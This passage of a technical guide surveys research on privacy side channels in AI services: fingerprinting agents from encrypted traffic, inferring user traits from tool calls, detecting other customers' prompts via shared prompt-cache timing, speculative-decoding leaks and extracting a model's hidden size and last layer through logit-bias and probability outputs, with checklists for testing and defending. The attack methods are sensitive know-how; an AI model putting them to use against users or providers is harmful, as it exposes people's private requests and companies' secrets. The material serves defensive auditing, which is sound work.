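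Running such a system also takes continuing effort. *Detecting Shadow AI* (November 2026), which is about finding unauthorised AI agents on company computers, takes the traffic results as proof that agent behaviour can in principle be learned from the network. It notes that the approach requires a recording point on the network path and classifiers trained for each agent and provider. Even then, the result is only a probability and doesn't identify the user or program responsible. The classifiers would also need retraining whenever a provider changed its model or serving software enough to alter the traffic. A national internet provider working for a government could manage this, but someone on the same hotel wifi would probably find it much harder unless they already knew whom they were looking for and which service that person used.

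## Measuring what an agent's tool calls and connections reveal

A chat exchange usually crosses the network as one upload followed by one streamed answer. An agent's task takes many such rounds, with pauses while tools run.

Suppose someone asks an agent to compare treatments for a thyroid disorder. The agent writes a plan, which produces a short burst of packets. It then runs a search, and the link goes quiet until the results arrive. It opens a dozen medical sites, sends their text to the model, pauses again and writes a long report. A different task would produce a different sequence of rounds, pauses and uploads. Grouping tokens helps to disguise a chat answer, but it does little to hide a 30-second pause while a tool draws a diagram.

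What an observer learns about an agent depends on where they observe it from. Researchers have measured what is visible on the link between user and agent, on the agent's own connections to websites and models, and to the companies that run its tools.

### The link between user and agent

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can make by adding instructions, reference files and tools. A GPT's tools run on OpenAI's servers, so an observer near the user can't see which outside services the GPT calls. The observer sees the packets between the browser and OpenAI, plus anything the browser itself loads from other sites.

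Even so, the recordings differ visibly by activity. When a GPT draws a diagram, it writes a description of the layout and makes one slow call to an outside service. The link then stays idle for a long time before the browser sends several more requests. A literature search makes a quick call and then returns a long stream of text. Image generation involves a description, a wait and a large transfer, while plain conversation produces a fairly even flow.

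The team's system, AgentPrint, uses such patterns to identify both the activity and the GPT. The researchers chose 50 popular GPTs, leaving out duplicates and those that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. These 50 received about two-thirds of all visits to the 500 most popular GPTs. The researchers prepared 150 prompts for each GPT to trigger its special functions, and collected 7,311 usable recordings. They trained a neural network on the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction during short slices of time. These totals don't depend on the length of each token, so grouping and padding tokens, as many providers already do, doesn't remove the pattern.

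The table gives AgentPrint's F1 scores for identifying the GPT. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, which is high only when both are high.

| Traffic recorded | Only the 50 GPTs | With 166 other GPTs added |
|---|---|---|
| Browser and OpenAI | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| Everything the browser loaded | 0.866 | 0.848 |

GPTs that called unusual outside services, ran code or made images were the easiest to recognise. AgentPrint tended to confuse general-purpose GPTs that mostly wrote text. It also sorted conversations into five activities: calling an outside service, analysing a document, making an image, sending the user to a link, and writing plain text. The F1 score for this was 0.924 in the paper's main text and 0.889 in its appendix, with no explanation for the difference.

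The prompts made the task easier than it would be in practice. Zhang and colleagues point out that an email-writing GPT answers a casual health question only in text, so its traffic looks like any other GPT's. They designed their prompts to avoid such exchanges and discarded text-only answers of under 500 characters. They made the task harder in other ways, such as giving similar GPTs identical prompts.

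The test with unfamiliar GPTs is also easier than real use. It added only 428 recordings to the 7,311, so about 94% of the traffic still came from the 50 listed GPTs. Even among the top 500 GPTs, a third of visits went to ones outside the 50, and many people use ChatGPT without any GPT. Precision would fall as the share of unlisted traffic rose, for the same base-rate reasons as in chat.

### From a list of agents to an occupation

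Zhang and colleagues then examined what a person's choice of agents reveals about them, using occupation as an example. They used O\*NET, an American database that breaks 923 occupations down into detailed work activities. They listed the activities each agent could help with and scored how well these matched each of 12 broad groups of occupations. They then ranked the 12 groups for each person by adding up the scores for the person's favourite agents, with more weight on the most used.

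For 3,306 simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful, the correct group was among the top three 73.9% of the time. Across all 923 occupations, the figure was 58.9%. Picking three of the 12 groups at random would succeed 25% of the time, and always picking the three largest could do better.

The simulated results are somewhat circular, because the researchers used O\*NET both to create the users and to score the agents. A test with 49 real people is better evidence. It gave 69.1%, though with so few people, chance could move the result by about 13 percentage points in either direction. The researchers also asked these people which agents they preferred rather than recording their traffic, then scrambled the lists slightly to imitate the traffic classifier's mistakes.

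A list of someone's favourite agents gives a fair idea of their occupation. It's much less clear that an internet provider could compile that list from a household's traffic. AgentPrint assumes that a person talks to one agent at a time and that the observer can separate that traffic from everything else the person does online.

### The sites a research agent visits

Some people run research agents on their own computers so that no AI company sees their questions. But the agent then contacts every website directly, so the user's internet provider can collect a list of hostnames that it wouldn't see if the agent ran on an AI company's servers.

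In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) found that local research agents visited roughly 70 to 140 domains per prompt. The team showed GPT-4o five lists of visited domains with the prompts that had produced them, then had it guess the prompts behind 20 new lists. Another model scored each guess from 0 to 1 on several measures. With an open-source agent called GPT Researcher, guesses averaged 0.77 for having the same purpose as the real prompt, 0.735 for needing the same kind of source, and 0.52 for naming the same subjects.

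The abstract describes this as recovering "over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge" of prompts, which is easy to misread as 73% of prompts. The scoring is also lenient for guesses based on little data, which still scored 0.345 for purpose when only 2% of the domains, or one or two per prompt, were available. On a measure of sentence similarity, guesses from the full lists scored 0.49, close to the 0.5 that Weiss and colleagues required to count a chatbot's answer as successfully reconstructed, though the two tests may not be strictly comparable.

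A guess that scores well is more alarming for some topics than for others. Jeong and colleagues would count "How do work visas differ across southern Europe?" as a successful reconstruction of a request to compare Italy's and Spain's visas for digital nomads. Few people would mind an internet provider knowing that much, but someone researching abortion clinics might mind a great deal, even if the guess got the city wrong.

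Nearly all the information was in the site names. Adding visit times gave no consistent improvement, and the score for purpose fell to 0.725. Using full web addresses raised the purpose score to 0.81 and sentence similarity to 0.62. An employer that decrypts its staff's web traffic could see the full addresses.

The choice of agent made a larger difference. On the same prompts, two other open-source agents, AutoGen and Browser-Use, scored 0.565 and 0.54 for purpose. GPT Researcher probably scored higher partly because it consults a wider range of sources. The data also differed. AutoGen's lists came from real network traffic, which included advertising and tracking domains, while the others came from logs of the sites visited. An internet provider would see those extra domains, so it would probably score below 0.77 for GPT Researcher. The approach also assumes that the user has no VPN and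 no encrypted DNS.

Running decoy tasks and visiting fewer sites both reduced the leak. One decoy alongside the real task lowered the score for purpose from 0.77 to 0.61, and five lowered it to 0.565. Three decoys gave 0.645, which is worse than one, so small differences don't mean much with 20 test prompts. Visiting a tenth of the domains also lowered the score to 0.61 and barely changed the quality of the agent's reports, as graded by a language model. Visiting fewer sites looks like the better option because it also saves time and money, while each decoy requires an extra research run.

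### From sites to personal traits

The same study tested whether a week of an agent's traffic reveals its user's traits. The researchers used invented people, each with 32 recorded traits. For each person, a language model wrote three to five prompts for each of seven sessions. The prompts stated or implied five of the person's traits. For 35 of these people, another model then guessed all 32 traits from the domains in the agent's traffic.

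The headline figure of "up to 19 of 32" traits counts any trait with a similarity score above 0.7. For most people, 12 to 14 traits met that threshold with seven sessions, and six to ten with three. Observing more sessions reveals more traits, as long as the observer can tell that the sessions belong to the same person.

The highest scores were 0.98 for health insurance, 0.90 for veteran status and 0.88 for employment status. But most American adults have health insurance and few are veterans, so an observer who always guessed "insured" and "not a veteran" would usually be right without seeing any traffic. The study doesn't report how well such guesses would do, so its scores for traits are weak evidence about how much the traffic adds.

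### Browsing patterns without site names

A VPN hides the hostnames from the internet provider, but packet sizes and times remain visible. *PersonaFingerprint* (Song, Wang and Martin, 2026) tested whether these alone reveal a browsing style. One language model played a character, such as a price-sensitive shopper or a cautious older user, and decided what to do next on a page. A second agent carried out the clicks and scrolling in a real browser. The researchers ran 15 characters on ten sites, including Amazon, YouTube and LinkedIn, and split the traffic into about 800,000 windows of 1,000 packets each.

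With traffic from all ten sites mixed together, a classifier identified the right character for about 84% of windows. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time, since there were 16 possible answers, including an "other" category made up of additional characters. Accuracy rose from 55% with 500 training windows per character to 84% with 5,000.

On average, the classifier assigned 34.4% of windows that belonged in the "other" category, which covers unlisted characters, to one of the 15 listed characters. Three characters accounted for over half of those errors for each site. A company that profiled people this way would confidently mislabel many of them.

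The results probably apply more to agents than to people. All of a character's sessions came from a single written description, so the classifier may have learned to recognise 15 sets of instructions to an agent. Two thrifty people doing their own online shopping could differ far more than two agent sessions with the same prompt. The researchers leave tests on real users to future work. The finding still applies fairly directly to anyone who deploys browsing agents, because an agent with fixed instructions may have a recognisable style across different websites.

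Real VPN traffic would be harder to classify. The researchers took each window from a single connection, but a VPN normally carries all of a device's connections through one tunnel, so an observer would first have to separate them.

### Teams of agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents, which each send requests to a model and exchange messages with one another. The benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues includes teams of two to five agents working on ten types of task: bargaining, research, coding, databases, bug fixing, resolving software issues, report writing, clinical reasoning, contract analysis and debate. Each type had 15 tasks, which the teams repeated up to 15 times. The observer could see only the traffic between the agents and the model, not the messages between agents.

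The researchers either let every agent in a team contact every other or had a central planner hand out the work and combine the results. The table gives the balanced accuracy for identifying the type of task, where guessing would score 10%.

| Traffic available to the classifier | All agents connected | Central planner |
|---|---|---|
| All agents, all features | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| All agents, without any measure of size | 54.0% | 58.7% |
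| One agent | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Up to four agents | 84.3% | 85.9% |

The results without packet sizes matter most to a defender because they rely on request timing, idle periods and the order of events, which padding every packet to the same length would not remove. Padding could still help considerably, since accuracy was about 30 points higher when the classifier also had packet sizes.

Much of that extra accuracy may come from the length of each task's material. The most informative feature in both arrangements was the size of the bursts that agents sent to the model. The researchers had excluded the equivalent traffic from their chat experiments to stop prompt length from revealing the answer, but they kept it here. The ten types of task came from several collections, and a contract is longer than an exam question about a patient. An observer might not be able to identify "legal work"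 as a category at a law firm whose agents handle both contracts and short legal questions.

The pattern also depends on how the team is organised. A classifier scored 83.0% when trained and tested on the same arrangement, but 52.0% when trained on one and tested on the other. An outsider would therefore need training data from a similar system, which is easier to get for a popular open-source framework than for one a company built itself.

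The paper's abstract reports 2,838 team executions, but according to the methods section, the researchers kept 3,970. The abstract also reports a top accuracy of 90.7%, which is higher than any in the detailed results. Neither discrepancy changes the overall conclusion, but readers shouldn't rely heavily on any precise figure from this experiment.

The setting is a bigger limitation. Every agent ran the same small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on a local machine, and the researchers recorded the traffic inside that machine before it crossed any real network. Using one model let them isolate the effect of the task. But today's commercial agents use much stronger models, work for hours and call many more tools. Longer runs give an observer more data but also vary more between attempts, and the experiment can't show which effect is larger.

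### What tool operators can infer

A tool operator can read the calls that reach its server, so it doesn't need to infer their contents from packet sizes. The open question is how much those calls reveal about the person using the agent.

In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built PrivacyTrace, a benchmark that measures what an agent's tool calls reveal about its user. They created 1,000 synthetic people whose ages, nationalities, religions, incomes and other characteristics roughly matched official statistics for 26 countries. For each person, an agent carried out one task in each of four areas: travel, health, shopping and career learning. It used real tools from 25 MCP servers and made 67,950 calls over the 4,000 tasks. A language model then tried to guess 17 attributes of each person from the record of calls.

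The model guessed 26.25% of attributes correctly when given the full record of one task, and 17.97% when given only a list of the attributes and their possible values. The difference of about eight points is the best estimate of what the tool calls added. Three other models scored between 25% and 28%. The cheapest of the four cost about a cent per task, so price wouldn't deter an operator from trying this on its logs.

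The average combines very different results for different attributes. The model recovered only 35 of 16,000 names, email addresses, phone numbers and government identity numbers, which were four of the 17 attributes. On the other 13, it was right about 34% of the time, compared with roughly 24% for guessing. It got citizenship right in 58% of cases and religion in 50%, but guessing a common answer would often be right for attributes like these, since about half of the synthetic population lived in China or India.

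The researchers then removed parts of the record to find out where the information was.

| What the model received | Attributes guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 17.97% |
| Servers, tool names and order of calls | 14.53% |
| The same, plus results | 24.54% |
| The same, plus arguments | 27.71% |
| Full record | 26.25% |

Arguments and results are content, not metadata. Without them, the model did worse than with no record at all, apparently because it drew mistaken conclusions from the tool names. The arguments alone were more useful than the full record, perhaps because a result often lists options that have nothing to do with the user. A flight search, for example, takes one departure city and returns dozens of airlines. PrivacyTrace therefore supports the claim that an operator can learn something about a user by reading what the agent sends it, which is narrower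 than its description of tool calls as a "side channel" suggests.

Bare call patterns may still be harmful. Every synthetic person carried out one health, one travel, one shopping and one career task, so the choice of subject couldn't distinguish them. In real life, that choice can be the most revealing part, as with the tool named after a register of HIV prescriptions. The guesses also came from general-purpose language models with no training on call patterns, whereas AgentPrint's classifier learned from thousands of labelled recordings.

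The design probably also inflates the results, because both the model that wrote each task and the model that played the user saw the person's full profile. The task writer was instructed to leave out identifiers and irrelevant sensitive details, but a task written to suit a profile may still contain more clues than a real request. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that matching population statistics doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour.

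Combining records made the guesses better. An operator that saw only the calls to its own server scored 24.24%, while someone who could link all four of a person's tasks scored 32.77%. Few individual tool operators could link tasks this way, but a company that runs a gateway for all of a customer's MCP traffic could. The servers that revealed the most included those for maps, flights, web search, weather and the time of day. A request for the local time reveals roughly where the user is.

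One tool in the benchmark, BioMCP, has a "thought" field where the agent can write its reasoning. The operator receives anything the agent writes there, even if the developer has otherwise carefully kept the conversation private. This leak is easy to overlook because the field is part of the tool's specification and the tool is working as designed.

### What to record when testing an agent

A company that tests its own agent has advantages over these researchers. It knows the real tasks, it can record at every point along the path, and it can find out how often sensitive tasks actually occur. The following records would let it measure its own exposure:

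- The time, size and direction of every packet, captured on the network. The agent's own log leaves out advertising, telemetry and other background traffic, so keep it as a separate record for comparison.
- Every hostname that the agent contacts, with a note of which task caused it. Mark the hostnames that would reveal the subject by themselves, such as a specialist clinic or a takeover target.
- The start and end of each model request and tool call. These times show which pauses come from a particular tool.
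- The full arguments, results and error messages for each tool operator. For each argument, note whether the tool needs it, and look for free-text fields that invite the agent to explain itself.
- Whatever would let an observer link one session to the next, such as a fixed network address, a shared credential or a customer number.
- The model, its host, the agent's instructions, the list of tools and the way any team is organised. Repeat the test when one of these changes, because an old result may no longer apply.
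- Several runs of each task, and several different tasks of each type. Keep all the runs of a task together when dividing the data into training and test sets.
- A large sample of ordinary work that has nothing to do with the sensitive task, along with the share of real traffic that the sensitive task makes up, for estimating false alarms.
- The score for guessing without any traffic. If 90% of a company's agents do customer support, a classifier that names the task correctly 90% of the time may have learned nothing.

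The recordings need as much protection as the conversations because they contain the arguments and results in readable form, next to labels for what each user was doing. Synthetic users and tasks are safer for the first rounds of testing. If the company later needs real traffic, it should get the users' consent and delete the arguments and results once it has worked out which of them the tools need.

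## Checking response times, shared caches and API fields

Other customers of an AI service can see only their own response times and the data the service returns to them. Some of the shortcuts that make AI services faster and cheaper make these depend on what other people have sent, which can leak information about those people's requests. Some services have also returned data that revealed details of the model itself.

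### Why response times depend on content

Before a model writes its first token, it has to process the whole prompt, which takes a lot of time and computation when the prompt is long. Many prompts begin the same way, because a company's assistant puts the same instructions and tool descriptions at the start of every request. Prompt caching stores the model's intermediate results for that opening and reuses them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. The model then processes only the rest, so its answer starts sooner. A request that reuses stored results is called a hit, and one that doesn't is a miss.

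A sender who sees a fast start can therefore infer that somebody recently sent the same opening. This leaks information only if the sender shares the cache with strangers, since otherwise the earlier request came from the sender's own account. For example, someone who has obtained what looks like a competitor's confidential instructions could learn whether they are genuine and in use by sending them and timing the response.

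Speculative decoding speeds up the answer instead of the prompt. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which takes much less time than writing them one by one. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, then the process repeats. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) reports that this can double a model's speed. The small model predicts some text much better than other text, so the timing of the answer depends on its content. For example, a standard disclaimer arrives in quick bursts, while an unusual surname arrives slowly.

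### The 2024 audit of shared caches

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. By then, some had announced prompt caching, but customers often couldn't tell who shared a cache with whom. The researchers measured how quickly each service began to answer prompts whose openings it had just processed, and compared those times with the times for new prompts made of random letters. Without caching, both kinds of prompt should produce the same distribution of times.

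They tested this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

*D* = maximum over *t* of [F_hit(*t*) − F_miss(*t*)]

F(*t*) is the share of answers that started within *t* seconds. If 90% of the repeated prompts but only 40% of the new ones got an answer within half a second, the gap would be 50 percentage points. The team reported caching only when a gap that large had less than a one in 100 million chance of occurring without caching. With 250 measurements of each kind, the gap must be at least about 27 points. They ran the comparison within a single account, then between accounts in one organisation, then between unrelated organisations.

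The tests detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. At seven of the eight (Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), unrelated customers shared a cache. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching, and not the chat model tested. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies documented.

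A single response time was a fairly good sign of a cache hit. The area under the precision-recall curve was mostly around 0.8 but fell towards chance when prompts were much shorter than 1,000 tokens.

Gu and colleagues disclosed the results to the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

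The audit doesn't rule out caching at the other nine providers. One of them, DeepSeek, did cache prompts. Its responses included the number of tokens read from the cache, but its response times didn't differ measurably between cached and uncached prompts. It kept each user's cache separate.

Confirming a guess is also much easier than reading a stranger's prompt. Gu and colleagues couldn't recover prompts token by token in practice, because a single wrong token makes every later guess fail and each guess leaves its own copy in the cache. On a commercial service, a later team recovered at most eight consecutive words of a text it had planted itself. Each word came from a known list of four, so the team recovered 16 bits in total. So the people most at risk are those whose prompts contain long passages that an outsider already has or can guess.

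### Gateways that merge their customers

A provider can only keep caches separate for the accounts it sees. Many companies reach models through a gateway, a service that offers multiple providers' models through one interface. If the gateway forwards everyone's requests with its own credential, the provider sees one customer and lets all of the gateway's users share a cache.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested in late 2025 whether OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks shared caches between accounts. None did when the accounts connected directly, but all three did when the same requests went through the gateway OpenRouter in its default mode. The sharing stopped when each user gave OpenRouter their own provider credential.

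The OpenAI result shows how a timing test can miss a leak. Only 4.8% of the second user's requests were cache hits, so the two distributions of response times could differ by at most 4.8 percentage points, far below the roughly 27 required for detection. Fahey detected the sharing only because OpenAI's responses include a count of cached tokens. At Groq, where timing was also inconclusive, the count showed that caches were shared on every request.

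In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in software that companies run themselves. None of the five open-source gateways they ran gave each customer a separate credential by default. With a shared credential, all five let one customer detect another's cached text at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On OpenRouter, they found shared caches for 12 of 28 popular models, which carried about a third of the traffic in their sample. Eleven more gave inconclusive results, and four were not tested. They used one pair of accounts, so these figures show that the problem recurs but not how many users it affects.

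A gateway with thousands of customers will run out of separate caches unless the customers bring their own credentials. Sun and colleagues report that Anthropic separates caches by workspace and limits an organisation to 100 workspaces, and that a gateway can't simply buy extra organisations from OpenAI.

### What providers separate now

The table gives the current rules from the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, Microsoft's *prompt caching* and Google Cloud's *prompt caching*.

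| Service | Who can share a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Users in the same organisation and processing region |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Users in the same Azure subscription |
| Claude on Anthropic's API, its platform on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft Foundry | Users in the same workspace |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Users in the same organisation |
| Claude managed by Google | Users in the same organisation, according to Anthropic; the same project, according to Google |

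A customer that relies on separation between Google Cloud projects should ask Google to confirm it, since the two companies' pages disagree.

These rules protect companies from one another but not a company's users from each other. A hospital trust and its research partner may work in the same organisation, and a start-up may serve thousands of rival businesses from a single account. OpenAI lets developers attach a cache key to each request. It recommends a different key for each customer to help prevent users from checking one another's prompts, but does not guarantee that this will stop them. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues found that separate keys ended the sharing they could detect at OpenAI, but noted that the company documented the key as a way to sort requests, not to control access.

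Exposure also increases the longer cache entries last, because someone who shares the cache has more time to detect them. Anthropic keeps entries for at least five minutes, or an hour for a higher price. On its newer models, OpenAI keeps them for at least 30 minutes by default, and customers can pay for at least 12 hours. However, these OpenAI models match stored text only up to certain points, usually the end of a whole message, so correctly guessing a message's first few words normally reveals nothing.

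### Why delays don't replace separation

A provider could keep a shared cache and delay each hit so that it looks like a miss. Gu and colleagues suggested this as a possible fix, since the provider would still save computing time. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that separate caches are the more practical baseline, because they remove the cause of the leak.

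*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) gives a stronger argument against delays. A model server works through a queue, so when it skips part of one request, every request behind that one finishes earlier. On an otherwise idle test server, a cache hit on 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests queued behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Delaying the answer to the request that hit the cache doesn't change the timing of the other 16, which may belong to the same observer.

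They measured the leak as an advantage:

advantage = P(answer "cached" | text is cached) − P(answer "cached" | text is not cached)

Observers are scored from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). On a server running a recorded workload at up to half its capacity, an observer scored at least 0.98 from a single check on texts of 256 tokens or more. To cut the score to 0.1 on an idle server, random delays had to average 9 to 16 times the time the cache saved, or between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response. Few customers would accept such delays for a cache that saves them a fraction of a second.

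Sun and Xiao also proved that if a service allows a leak of at most ε per text, a customer's benefit from text that *k* other accounts wrote is at most of order *k*ε. When ε is zero, the customer gains nothing and only the provider benefits. So any speed-up that a customer notices from a stranger's text is itself a leak. The proof covers customers within ordinary rate limits and makes some assumptions about the server. The measurements come from the researchers' own machines, not a commercial service, but the basic argument doesn't depend on the exact figures.

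Other researchers have tried sharing only part of the cache. SafeKV, the system in the 2025 paper on selective sharing, keeps text private unless a detector classifies it as harmless. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) monitors for suspicious reuse between users and isolates the affected text. *Mirage* (2026) argues that any text such a system marks as sensitive must still be fully recomputed, even for innocent users. The detector's mistakes also cause leaks, and CacheSolidarity reacts only after serving the first hit from another user. Sun and Xiao detected that first hit with an advantage of about 0.98. Selective sharing can reduce exposure, but it's a poor choice for customers who need a guarantee.

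### What separation costs

The main providers no longer document any cache sharing between organisations, so the choice of whether customers share a cache is now mostly up to gateways, companies that run their own models, and developers with many customers in one account. Their costs depend on how often each customer returns.

Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens for ordinary input to Claude Fable 5.2, $10 for input written to the five-minute cache and $0.20 for input read from it. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions and receives 1,000 requests, close enough together that the cached copy never expires. The table shows the cost of processing the instructions.

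| Where the 1,000 requests come from | One shared cache | A cache for each customer | No cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 customers, 100 requests each | $2.10 | $2.98 | $80 |
| 100 customers, 10 requests each | $2.10 | $11.80 | $80 |
| 500 customers, 2 requests each | $2.10 | $51.00 | $80 |

Customers who use the assistant all day lose little when each customer has a separate cache instead of a shared one. Those who ask only two questions lose much more of the benefit of caching, though they are still better off than they would be without a cache.

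Sun and colleagues modelled the cost of separating caches with 5,713 requests from 3,000 real chat conversations, adding the long public instructions that coding agents use. Complete separation cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as sharing everything. The sample averaged fewer than two requests per conversation, so it probably overstates the cost of separation for a busy corporate customer. But the model also priced cached reads at 10% of ordinary input, and the rate for Fable 5.2 is 2.5%, which makes each missed chance to share relatively more expensive.

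Most of that cost is avoidable. The instructions of a public coding agent contain nothing private, so customers can safely share a cache for them and use separate caches from the first private token onwards. In the same model, this split cost only 1.7% to 2.5% more than sharing everything. It works only if the operator correctly classifies anything specific to a user, including retrieved documents and tool results, as private.

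Companies that run vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, can separate customers' cache entries by giving each customer a different value, called a salt. The server mixes the salt into its cache lookups so that only requests with the same salt match. Gateways that rely on a provider's API have fewer options. Sun and colleagues tried putting a visible customer code in the prompt. The code used only about 20 tokens, but in small local tests, two versions of it lowered the model's score from 100 out of 100 to 79 and 85.

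Giving each customer a separate cache also slows some requests. On Sun and Xiao's hardware, a cache hit saved 68 milliseconds for 1,024 tokens and about 300 for 4,096. A customer with a separate cache misses this saving on the first request but gets it on later ones, so separation would barely slow an agent that makes dozens of requests in a row.

### Speculative decoding since 2024

In the best-known results on speculative decoding, the observer is someone watching network traffic, not another customer. Carlini and Nasr recorded the gaps between encrypted packets from open-source systems that used speculative decoding and similar shortcuts, and identified the topic of a conversation with over 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could tell specific messages apart or infer the user's language. They notified OpenAI in January 2024 and Anthropic in April.

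Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used packet sizes to identify users' prompts. In speculative decoding, when the large model accepts several drafted tokens at once, the next packet is larger. Using this pattern, a classifier picked the right prompt from a list of 50 medical questions 78% to 100% of the time across four kinds of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for guessing. These tests used a low temperature, which makes repeated answers more alike. At a temperature of 1.0, the lowest accuracy fell to 24%. When the team trained the classifier on questions about common diseases rather than the users' actual prompts, it identified the disease or symptoms 20% to 40% of the time.

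An ordinary customer could exploit one of the four designs, which drafts text by looking up likely continuations in a store of existing documents. A correct draft indicates that the store contains that passage. Wei and colleagues extracted more than 25 tokens a second from such a store. Operators can prevent this by keeping confidential documents out of any store that customers' requests can reach.

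OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models that these researchers tested, and several providers now disguise packet sizes, which weakens the second method. Disguising sizes alone doesn't hide timing, though, and Carlini and Nasr report that their method still worked after services had fixed the earlier token-length leak. *Speedbumps* (2026) still lists speculative decoding as a possible side channel, citing these same two papers. Current services are therefore worth testing, though the leakage measured in the two papers is a poor estimate of how much those services leak.

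A provider can turn speculative decoding off for sensitive work, but it then loses a speed-up that Wei and colleagues put at two to five times. Even with it off, the total response time reveals the answer's approximate length. *Time Will Tell* (2024) points out that a longer answer takes longer to generate whatever the settings.

### Fields that revealed part of the model

At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which developers use to judge how confident the model is. Some also offer a "logit bias" setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to stop a model from using a particular word.

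In 2024, researchers showed that these features disclosed facts about the model that companies kept secret. The scores come from the model's last layer:

scores = *W* · *g*(prompt)

Here *g*(prompt) is a list of *h* numbers that the rest of the model computes, and *W* is a table of weights with one row per token and *h* columns. The number *h*, called the hidden size, is the model's width and often grows with its total size. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, but hidden sizes are usually only a few thousand. The 100,000 scores can therefore vary in only *h* independent ways, so anyone who obtains enough full sets of scores can work out *h*.

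Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to confirm hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048 for two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and to recover the last layer of both for under $20. They obtained GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden size for under $200 and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. In the same year, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta showed that probability outputs leak proprietary information.

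The last layer is only a small part of a model's weights. Carlini and colleagues checked their method on open models, including two from Meta's LLaMA family with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. The last layer contains about 131 million weights in the smaller model and 262 million in the larger, or roughly 2% and 0.4% of the total. Even the weights they recovered were still scrambled by an unknown mathematical transformation. Nobody could run a model from them, and stealing all of a model's weights from a server is a separate and much more serious problem. The result mattered mainly because few people had expected an API to reveal any exact weights.

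Before the disclosure, many APIs let customers apply a logit bias and receive the resulting probabilities. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the extraction or make it more expensive.

Response times can also reveal a model's design. Gu and colleagues inferred from cache hits that an OpenAI embedding model processes text strictly from left to right, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. Giving each customer a separate cache doesn't prevent this, because a customer can learn it from their own prompts. To keep such details secret, a provider would have to turn caching off for that model.

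### Checking a service

A company can check its own exposure in the following order, using only accounts it controls and invented text.

1. **Find out who shares the cache.** Start with the documentation for the exact platform, since Claude has different rules on different clouds. Then list every gateway, backup route and retry between the user and the provider, and note which credential each one uses. A test that finds no sharing is convincing only if the first account still gets hits on its own text, because a cache that failed to store anything looks the same as a separate one.

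2. **Measure whether hits and misses take different times.** This matters less if everyone who shares the cache trusts each other. Otherwise, time the requests queued behind a hit as well as the hit itself. Record the number of measurements and the smallest difference they could have detected, since a sample of 250 could miss the kind of leak that Fahey found at OpenAI.

3. **List every field that comes back, and who needs it.** Include the headers, because more than half of the services that Gu and colleagues audited returned their own processing times, often in undocumented fields. Whoever pays the bill needs the count of cached tokens, but a product rarely needs to pass it on to its users. Developers who measure a model's confidence need probabilities, and most chat products can leave them off. Removing the cached-token count doesn't fix a shared cache, because a user may still notice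 the hit in the response time or the price.

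## Choosing padding, batching and other traffic defences

Traffic defences disguise the size, timing or number of the pieces in a streamed answer by adding bytes, delay, or both. The table compares the main choices. None of them hides which service the user is connected to.

| Defence | What it hides | What it leaves visible | Bandwidth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning streaming off | The size and timing of each piece | Total size and total time | Slightly less | The user waits for the whole answer |
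| Padding each piece to a fixed length | The length of each piece | The number and timing of pieces | A little more | None |
| Padding each piece by a random length | Most of the length of each piece | The number and timing of pieces, and roughly the total length | A little more | None |
| Grouping several tokens | Lengths and gaps within a group | The length and timing of each group | Less | The first word waits for the rest of its group |
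| Adding dummy packets | Some of the sizes, gaps and number | Often enough for a classifier to work with | Two to three times as much in one simulation | None |
| Sending at a constant rate | Sizes, gaps and number while the stream runs | When the stream starts and stops | Much more, even when idle | Short, if the rate keeps up with the model |

Turning streaming off is the easiest option, and Microsoft recommends it to users who are worried about surveillance. The drawback is that the user sees nothing until the answer is finished, which takes ten seconds for a 500-token answer from a model that writes 50 tokens a second. This wait usually doesn't matter for an overnight report or an agent's intermediate steps, because nobody watches those appear word by word.

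Turning off streaming doesn't help against shared caches because, as Sun and Xiao point out, an observer who times their own requests needs only one token from each.

### Padding and grouping four pieces of text

Suppose a service streams four pieces of 2, 5, 3 and 9 bytes, 20 milliseconds apart.

| Defence | Sizes the observer sees | Total | Extra wait for the first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 5, 3, 9 | 19 bytes | None |
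| Pad each piece to 16 bytes | 16, 16, 16, 16 | 64 bytes | None |
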